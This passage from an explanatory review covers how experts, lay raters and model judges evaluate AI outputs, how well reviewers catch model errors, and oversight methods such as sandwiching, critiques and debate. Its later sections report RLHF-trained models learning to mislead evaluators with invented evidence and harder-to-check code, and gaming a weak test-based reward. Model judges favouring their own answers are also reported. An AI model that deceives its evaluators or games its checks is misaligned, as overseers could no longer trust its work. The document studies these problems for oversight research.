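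Experts may understand the criterion and the case in the same way and still disagree on principle about what a chatbot should do. More practice won't resolve this, and pressure to agree may teach some experts to hide their views. Developers need to ask for the experts' reasons, decide which standard the chatbot will follow, and say who made that decision.

The causes can overlap, as they did in the dispute over the chatbot's limits. A score of 4 required an answer to include a "clear role statement" and recommend professional care when warranted. A 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. No score fitted an answer that recommended a doctor and stayed within its role but never mentioned being an AI. A clearer scale would have rated the disclaimer and the referral separately. A and C might then have given the same scores, but they would still have disagreed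 about whether chatbots should have to include a disclaimer.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. They are probably right about the underlying disagreement, but Bentley and colleagues' results suggest that experts can apply a rule they might not have chosen, which is often all a developer needs from a rater. Asking experts to follow a shared standard is reasonable, as long as nobody presents their agreement as evidence that the standard is right.

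One doctor may be consistently stricter than another out of habit rather than principle. In HealthBench, differences in doctors' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases, how particular doctors reacted to them, and random noise. A common correction for leniency is to subtract each rater's average score. Psychiatrist C gave nearly every answer a 2 for a stated reason, so this correction would remove that objection along with the strictness.

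### What averaging does

Averaging is effective against random noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of the averaged theory-of-mind ratings in Riedl and Weidmann's study, shows how much it helps. If a single rater has an ICC of 0.2, the average of nine raters has a reliability of:

(9 × 0.2) / (1 + 8 × 0.2) = 1.8 / 2.6 ≈ 0.69

If two such panels rated the same answers, their averages would have a correlation of roughly 0.69. The benefit depends on where the raters start:

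| ICC of a single rater | Average of 3 raters | Average of 9 | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Counting too many raters overstates a panel's reliability. Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for most of their scales, but those figures are for ratings averaged over all 15 experts. Only eight to ten experts rated each session, and the same formula gives 0.69 to 0.76 for nine. The researchers caution that their published figures don't directly describe the averages they used, and they don't treat those averages as an error-free standard.

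A reliable average can still be wrong, since adding raters doesn't remove a mistake they all share. The formula also assumes that the raters are interchangeable members of one group. When they belong to groups with different standards, the average depends on how many raters come from each group. If six of nine psychiatrists share A's view and give an answer a 4, while three share C's and give it a 2, the average is 3.3. If three share A's view and six share C's, the same answer averages 2.7.

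An average also hides how much experts disagreed. An answer that three experts rate 1, 3 and 5 has the same mean as an answer they all rate 3, even though one expert found the first answer unacceptable and another found it excellent. A reward model trained only on the averages will treat the two answers as equally good.

Averaging experts' scores can produce a description of an answer that none of them would give. Psychiatrist A gave one answer a 4 and C gave it a 2. The average is 3, which on their scale means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive, and neither A nor C thought that description fitted. A model trained towards such averages might learn a style that none of the psychiatrists would recommend.

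### Preserving disagreement and still making a decision

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that developers store that outlook with each rating. Developers would check agreement separately for each quality and average the scores only where agreement is adequate. They could treat strong disagreement as a warning, for example by sending similar conversations to a person or making the chatbot more cautious. The researchers also point to jury learning, where a model learns to predict how different raters would judge an answer, so that developers can choose whose predicted judgements to count.

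Separate ratings would also make evaluations more informative. If six of ten doctors think an answer meets a criterion, a majority vote records the same verdict as if all ten did. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping all the ratings lets researchers distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that sided with a minority of doctors.

A chatbot can send only one reply. If experts disagree about whether a reply to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts should include a reminder that it comes from an AI, storing both opinions doesn't settle which one to follow. The outlooks that experts declare in advance may also predict their ratings poorly. Psychiatrist A put safety first and rated the answers as more harmful than C did, yet gave the highest scores overall.

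Developers could look for replies that every expert accepts. A short disclaimer would satisfy C and might not bother A, although B would want it to sound warm enough to keep the person talking. Developers could also let any expert veto an answer as unsafe, but only if they have kept the individual ratings. A veto makes sense for serious, specific dangers, such as an answer that describes a method of suicide. If it applied to every quality, the strictest rater would have control. C alone would have rejected at least 92% of the answers for failing to make the chatbot's limits clear.

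Developers can also choose different standards for different settings. On a crisis line, they know roughly who will make contact and can favour experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. With a general-purpose chatbot, it is often unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress, but developers still have to choose a default. If they average the experts' judgments, they set that default without anyone having to justify it.

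In most projects, it makes sense to keep the individual ratings, because they cost almost nothing to store and can't be recovered from an average. Collecting enough ratings to reveal a pattern is much more expensive. 94% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had ratings from only two doctors. When two doctors disagree, their ratings can't show whether one of them made a mistake or the profession is divided. Developers with a limited budget may learn more by having additional experts rate a few contested or dangerous cases than by adding a third rater to every case.

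## Whether lay raters or model judges can stand in for experts

To save experts' time, developers often have laypeople or other models judge outputs instead. Lay raters can report how an answer comes across to people like them, but they miss faults that professionals learn to look for. Model judges agree with experts fairly well when experts have already specified what to check, but they are less dependable without those criteria.

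### What lay raters notice and miss

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether laypeople notice when a chatbot's comforting reply also agrees with the user's explanation of events. For example, if someone says a friend cancelled dinner because she no longer cares about them, a reply can comfort them with or without accepting that explanation. The researchers distinguish soothing (giving comfort), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's explanation of events or moral judgement of others).

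GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the answers more soothing. As a friend, the model also endorsed more and reframed less, while as a therapist it did the opposite. In a sample of 90 answers, 94 American adults rated the two roles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

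The lay raters also used a simplified version of the experts' scoring guide. Two experts with clinical training coded 60 of the same answers. In the 30 cases where both experts marked a particular kind of endorsement as present, a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 (60%). The corresponding figures were 86% for soothing and 67% for reframing. With so few cases, the true figure for endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so it may be no harder to spot than reframing. But individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (intraclass correlation 0.08).

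The endorsements that raters missed are more worrying than the similar helpfulness ratings, because a developer who trains on lay preferences could make a chatbot more agreeable without any rater noticing. The similar ratings are less worrying partly because the roles differed only modestly. For example, the friend agreed with the person's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Endorsement can also be right when someone really has been treated badly, and the study didn't measure how the answers affected anyone.

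Lay raters also tend to be more generous than experts. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a group of crowd workers assess 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions about the replies. Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts' median rating.

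In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts called this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Averaging the crowd workers' ratings didn't close the gap with the experts, and neither did the hour of training that crowd workers for one of the four datasets had received.

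However, experts are poor substitutes for the people receiving support. On six of nine measures, crowd workers' ratings matched the recipients' own more closely than experts' ratings did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. Even so, developers who want to know whether a reply made someone feel understood should ask that person or someone similar. Experts are probably better placed to judge whether the reply was good for that person.

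### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt with the original request, one or more answers and instructions for grading them. It may have to check an answer against a rubric, give a score or pick the better of two answers. Software then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible verdicts. The judge usually has no special training in grading, so it relies on its general training and the prompt for information about the subject.

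Model judges have some known biases. They may favour the answer shown first, longer answers, or their own answers. Developers can deal with the order bias by randomising the order. Hiding the models' names doesn't reliably stop a judge from favouring its own answers, since it may still prefer its own style.

An early test in expert fields gave discouraging results. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users per field chose the better answer in each pair, as did GPT-4:

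| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4's agreement with experts was poor, since chance alone would give 50%. Telling it to act as an expert raised that agreement by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

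The written explanations suggest why GPT-4 and the experts differed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it named someone's probable condition from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like this and repeated details from the request or the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sided with lay users because developers had trained it mainly on lay preferences. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

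### Conflicting results from newer judges

Newer judges have done much better in some studies. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria written by a professional. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models mark whether answers to 101 of the tasks met each criterion. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. The comparison is fair because the researchers compared each model with each expert separately and averaged the results.

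Model judges have also matched experts without a separate rubric for each task. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The weakest of the five judges tested, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43.

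*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.5's judgments of ten pairs of AI-written research reports with those of 50 people who had graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Five of these experts judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58%.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 judged better than the experts. Suppose that, for every pair, each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Then:

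two experts agree: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

an expert agrees with a judge that always picks the more popular report: 70%

A judge can therefore agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another, just by siding with the majority more consistently than a single expert does. The estimate of 68% is also rough because it comes from only ten pairs, and its interval runs from 54% to 80%.

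*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found much worse agreement, using 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. A group of 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the physicians judged them on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, including their own answers.

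When the physicians saw the answers without citations, they ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities. The judges mostly agreed about the best system but ordered the others differently. To measure this, Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four systems form six possible pairs, so:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / 6

Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Averaged over the five qualities, Gemini scored 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. A panel combining the three judges scored −0.07. Five qualities with six pairs each make 30 pairs, so if there were no ties, the panel put 14 pairs in the same order as the physicians and 16 in the opposite order.

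Some of these reversals mean little, because the physicians found little difference in accuracy between Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.5 is a clearer case. It rated its own answers highly, but when the physicians judged accuracy, it lost more often than it won, by 21 percentage points.

The results are hard to compare directly because each study measured something different:

| Study | What the judge did | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
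|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Marked each criterion as met or not | Kappa 0.59 | Kappa 0.54–0.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Scored ideas on six qualities | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.43–0.59 |
| Artiles and colleagues | Chose the better report | 58% agreement | 68% agreement |
| Feng and colleagues | Compared answers on five qualities | Kappa 0.09–0.38 | Tau −0.20 to 0.47 |

### What could explain the conflict

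Akyürek and colleagues' judges had the easiest job in one respect, because an expert had already decided what mattered. For example, one criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A judge only has to find the discussion and doesn't need to know that the section is irrelevant. Feng and colleagues asked which answer was more accurate but didn't say which facts to check.

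Kumar and colleagues' results support this explanation, because the same judge did much better on some questions than on others about the same conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether a supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which can usually be judged by looking for questions. Its agreement was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, which takes more interpretation. Agreement between pairs of experts on that question ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

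Explicit criteria can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-6 Astra matched experts on qualities as broad as novelty. Such criteria may also leave out things an expert would notice, and a rubric can make a judge and an expert agree by limiting both to the same list. Feng and colleagues chose direct comparisons partly because *JudgmentBench* (2026) had found them substantially more accurate than rubrics, especially in fields that require a lot of expertise.

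Letting models grade their own answers probably explains part of the poor result on clinical questions. GPT-5.5 was the worst judge there but did reasonably well on research reports, where none of the methods it compared was its own. Self-preference changes a ranking only when the judge's own answers are ranked against others. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on research ideas, but it had generated all 72 of them, so giving each one an extra point would not have changed the correlation.

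A ranking of systems can also be less accurate than the individual judgements behind it. Suppose doctors prefer system A to system B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and two judges each agree with the doctors in 80 of the 100. If the first judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both directions, it reverses 12 of A's wins and eight of B's, so A still wins by 56 to 44. If all 20 of the second judge's mistakes favour B, then B wins by 60 to 40, which reverses the doctors' ranking.

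Feng and colleagues' judges might therefore have agreed with physicians on many individual comparisons and still produced a poor ranking. Others can check this because the researchers have published all the questions, answers and ratings. Checking would be useful because a developer choosing between two systems needs the right ranking, while someone screening individual answers needs the right verdict on each one.

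A judge's strength affects how well it matches experts within a study, but doesn't explain the differences between studies. Stronger judges matched experts better on research ideas, and the smallest of Akyürek and colleagues' three judges did worst. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much newer than GPT-4.1, which did well in law and finance. Feng and colleagues had their judges reason only minimally before answering, which may have hurt their performance.

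Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge can match them, because no judge can agree with all the experts when they contradict one another. The physicians' kappas were between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for ease of verification. However, random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of comparisons, so it can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 rated itself so much higher than the physicians did. Nor does it explain why the experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study agreed with one another more often than they agreed with the judge, GPT-4.

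The most likely explanation is that vague criteria and self-preference combined, and that the ranking measure made their effect more visible. No study has tested this directly. Researchers could give the same judge the same clinical answers with and without a physician's criteria, leave out the judge's own answers, and report agreement on both individual comparisons and rankings.

### What it means to match the experts

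Matching the experts can be easier than it sounds if the judge is compared with their average. Because averaging reduces noise, even another expert would agree with the average more closely than with a single colleague. If r is the agreement between two individual experts and R is the reliability of the average, as given by the Spearman–Brown formula, then roughly:

expected agreement of an additional expert with the average = √(r × R)

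If three experts' ratings correlate with one another at 0.57, the reliability of their average (R) is 0.80, and a fourth expert's ratings should correlate with that average at about 0.67. If GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is a correlation with the average, it is lower than would be expected from another expert.

Chi and colleagues did compare their two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, with the average of two experts, and they warn against concluding that the judges outperformed people. The column for a third expert below is an estimate from the formula, which is only approximate for the weighted kappas they report:

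| | Two experts with each other | Third expert with their average (estimate) | Model judges with their average | Lay average with their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.41 |

The model judges were probably worse than a third expert at recognising soothing. They seem to have been better at recognising endorsement, but the experts' agreement on endorsement is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay average on endorsement is also close to the estimate for a third expert, even though lay raters missed many of the clearest cases, so a single agreement figure can hide the most important mistakes.

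Rubrics have a similar problem. Akyürek and colleagues' experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, but kappa counts every criterion equally. A judge could match experts overall because it is very reliable on minor points, even if it is less reliable on the criteria that identify dangerous legal advice. Before trusting a judge, developers should check its ratings on the critical criteria separately, especially where two experts agree and the judge doesn't.

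A model judge and an expert can agree and both be wrong, just as two experts can if they learned the same outdated guideline. A shared preference for length may be an example. Feng and colleagues' model judges agreed with physicians most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer. Longer answers often are more complete, but the physicians also tended to rate them as more accurate, which is harder to justify. The longer answers may have been more accurate, or the extra detail may have impressed both the physicians and the models.

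Model judges may also share errors. Chi and colleagues' two judges agreed with each other about endorsement at 0.75, more closely than either agreed with the experts. The judges may be more consistent than people, or similar training may have given them similar tendencies. In Feng and colleagues' study, a combined panel of judges matched the physicians less well than Gemini or Claude did alone.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest using model judges to eliminate the weakest systems and experts to compare the rest. But Feng and colleagues' judges were better at finding the best system than at ordering the others, and GPT-5.5 gave a favourable assessment to the system physicians liked least. Model judges seem safer as graders that apply experts' criteria to many answers, with experts regularly checking a sample. That sample should include some answers that can be checked independently, such as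 against a current guideline or the patient's eventual diagnosis, because otherwise experts may miss the same mistakes as the judge.

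## Whether experts notice when a model is wrong

Having experts check a sample of a model judge's grades helps only if they notice the bad ones and act on them. Because nobody can check everything, they also have to know when to look closely. A dietitian who studies every reply about kidney disease may still skim one about breakfast cereal and miss dangerous advice in it.

### Planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted mistakes in a model's scores to measure how often experts notice them. They built a model judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with ones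 at least two points away. They told the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers analysed. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts also rejected 10% of the scores that were right or nearly right. Large errors were easier to notice, with experts catching 55% of the scores that were four points off and 29% of those two points off.

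How useful this is depends on how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it gives 1,000 scores and 50 of them are badly wrong. At these rates, experts would catch 22 of the 50 bad scores but also reject 95 of the 950 good ones, so only 22 of their 117 objections, or 19%, would be right. In the experiment, about 59% of objections were right because planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores analysed. As judges improve, a larger share of experts' objections will be wrong unless experts also get better at telling good scores from bad ones.

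Adding reviewers should help, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because experts often miss the same things. With independent mistakes, the chance that at least one of three experts would catch an error is 1 − 0.56³, or 82%, though the chance of a false alarm would also rise, to 27%. One video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of cell division, although cells copy their DNA before division starts. The model judge flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They were experts in teaching, not necessarily in biology, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

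Dong and colleagues planted only errors that people could verify from the video. Experts may therefore catch fewer than 44% of mistakes that take outside knowledge to recognise.

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a good score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own. An expert who thought the judge was wrong usually had good reason to leave their rating alone, because they had already rated the video. Only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error moved towards the false score. The experiment gives little evidence about whether experts would act in a real review, where they would have to overrule the judge or report the mistake.

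### Confident and mistaken

People who work with AI agents do have to act, because the agent's mistakes end up in their own work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

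Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Halfway through, participants saw the results for their first three solutions, but this barely changed their confidence.

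Few of them had simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each of the 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant to the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to "check" its work would expose this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, and an accountant might think of this test immediately.

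Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

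Confidence was a poor guide, but people had some sense of how carefully they had worked. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they succeeded. They also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time presumably went on the repair. To decide which reviews to repeat, an organisation might learn more by asking experts whether they checked less carefully than usual, rather than how sure they are.

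### Knowing when to look

An obvious failure can prompt people to look more closely, but the effect may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits older research on automation, in which people monitor a system less after it has worked well for a while.

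People's performance also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Their checks became better targeted, though not more frequent, and they understood the results better. Seeing their earlier failures may have taught them what to look for, or they may have just had more practice.

Professional programmers use similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a task that took unusually long. Afterwards, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, even though code with a silent defect also passes its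 tests.

Some of these shortcuts are reasonable. One developer let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Shortcuts become dangerous when people misjudge which work is low-risk or which evidence is good enough.

An alternative is to fix the points of review in advance, so that review doesn't depend on someone sensing that something is wrong. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out entire social science studies, either without interruption or with a person approving the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Critical failures occurred in 72 of 100 studies without review and 16 of 100 with it.

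That is a large improvement, but the reviewed version also used fixed code to prepare and analyse the data, while agents wrote this code in the other version. A follow-up with 80 studies suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how reviewers spotted problems. Even with review, 35% of the studies lacked a credible method for their causal claims, so a scheduled review doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will find a weakness or that the available data can fix it.

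### Letting the model decide when to ask

A model's confidence could also be used to decide when to consult a person. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions that tested scientific knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question and gave a confidence level. More than 420 online participants, not selected for expertise, answered the same questions. Software then used the model's answer when its confidence was high and people's answer when it was low.

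On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the participants 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so software that always chose correctly between their answers would have scored about 78%. The actual software achieved less than a twentieth of that possible improvement, because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

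Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the model was least sure of. When participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. People improved mostly by accepting good suggestions and got much less help with catching the model's mistakes, where help would have been most valuable.

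Experts might do considerably better than laypeople. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the participants scored 44% and the model 68%. A physicist would know the answers to many physics questions that laypeople have to guess, and would presumably be right more often when the model is wrong. Doctors in the Pakistani trial sometimes outperformed GPT-4o, but that trial scored written reasoning, so the results aren't directly comparable.

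Even experts can't catch a model's confident mistakes if the software only shows them questions the model is unsure about. Like laypeople, experts can also be swayed by plausible suggestions, though they may be better at rejecting them. No one has yet repeated this experiment with specialists, so it's unclear how much they would add.

In one set of deception problems, the participants were good at recognising signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Choosing which problems to send to people by type might therefore work, even though choosing them by the model's confidence does not.

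### Testing supervisors who know less than the model

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The test, which became known as sandwiching, uses a task at which the model is better than laypeople but worse than experts. Laypeople try to get good results from the model, using whatever assistance the researchers want to test but no help from the experts. The experts then check the results. If the laypeople did about as well as experts would have, the assistance might also help experts supervise a model that knows more than they do.

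In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of sandwiching with difficult multiple-choice questions, using answer keys instead of a final check by experts. Participants who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the result as a first proof of concept for sandwiching.

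The instructions gave participants some useful tactics, such as asking the chatbot to quote the relevant part of a story and then searching the text to make sure the quotation was real. Participants could also ask for the best arguments for and against each answer, or have the chatbot criticise its earlier replies. Because the chatbot tended not to contradict itself, the instructions suggested resetting it several times, much as an expert today might start a new chat.

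These results are more encouraging than Xu and colleagues' 0.4 points. This may be because Bowman and colleagues' participants could ask questions, while Xu and colleagues' participants saw fixed suggestions or a list of smaller questions. The 2022 chatbot was also much weaker, so people had more to add.

Sandwiching depends on experts who can reliably tell whether the final answer is right. The twelve teaching experts who accepted the mistake about DNA would have approved a bad result. Once a model is better than every available expert at a task, researchers can no longer run the test directly on that task. They have to hope that methods that worked on easier tasks will carry over.

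### Critiques and debate

Two of the main kinds of assistance that sandwiching can test are critiques and debate. With critiques, a model points out possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. This can turn a search for mistakes into the easier job of checking a specific claim. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read model-written critiques.

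Dong and colleagues' judge also gave experts reasons as well as scores. On the scores the researchers had not tampered with, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they read the judge's comments. But the researcher who decided the correct scores had also read the comments. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the experts' original ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos a second time without the judge, so a second look might explain part of the gain.

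The experts also agreed with one another more after reading the comments, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues count this as separate evidence that the judge helped, but that seems too generous, because twelve people who read the same comments will tend to agree more even if the comments are wrong. The mistake about DNA is better evidence, because none of the experts had noticed it, and anyone with a biology textbook can check it once someone points it out.

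Models can also debate as the people in Irving and Askell's experiments did, arguing for different answers while a person chooses the winner. The hope is that falsehoods will be harder to defend when an opponent can expose them. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had checked, and many professional disagreements don't have an agreed text to quote from.

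More recent results suggest that how a model's output is presented matters a lot. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues found that people and AI together could check facts better than either alone, but that simply showing people the model's output often didn't help. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, people who saw two possible answers tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. Judges of a debate could easily have the same habit, though this experiment wasn't a debate because neither answer's explanation responded to the other's. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still described the experimental evidence for debate as limited.

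Asking people a series of smaller questions also had mixed results, improving accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but not at all on deception. GPT-5-mini had divided the conversations by subject, so someone looking for suspicious behaviour might receive questions about gardening advice. An expert who uses this kind of help should check that the smaller questions still address the one they need to answer.

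### Training that makes mistakes more convincing

Training may make a model's mistakes harder to see, so the assistance given to evaluators has to keep up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect under fairly ordinary conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people or a reward model will rate highly.

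They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The 35 people who judged the answers were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Ten students with programming experience judged the code.

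After training, people approved the models' work more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before the model was trained on general human preferences and 70.2% afterwards. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

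The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Nobody had told the models to mislead. A technique that almost perfectly detected planted misbehaviour in another model did no better than chance on these models.

The programming result needs careful interpretation because the reward had much the same weakness as the evaluators. The researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It isn't surprising that the model learned to exploit this weakness, but the setup is a fair imitation of what happens when developers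 train on the judgements of hurried people.

Both models were tiny by today's standards, and experts with more time would probably have caught more mistakes, so the size of the effect may be quite different now. But a similar problem appeared in the more recent model that learned to satisfy its rubric while its answers became less accurate, although the graders there were other models. Neither experiment shows what happens when the raters are specialists with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also heard only the model's side of the argument, so a critic or an opponent might have protected them.

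### When the model supplies the main ideas

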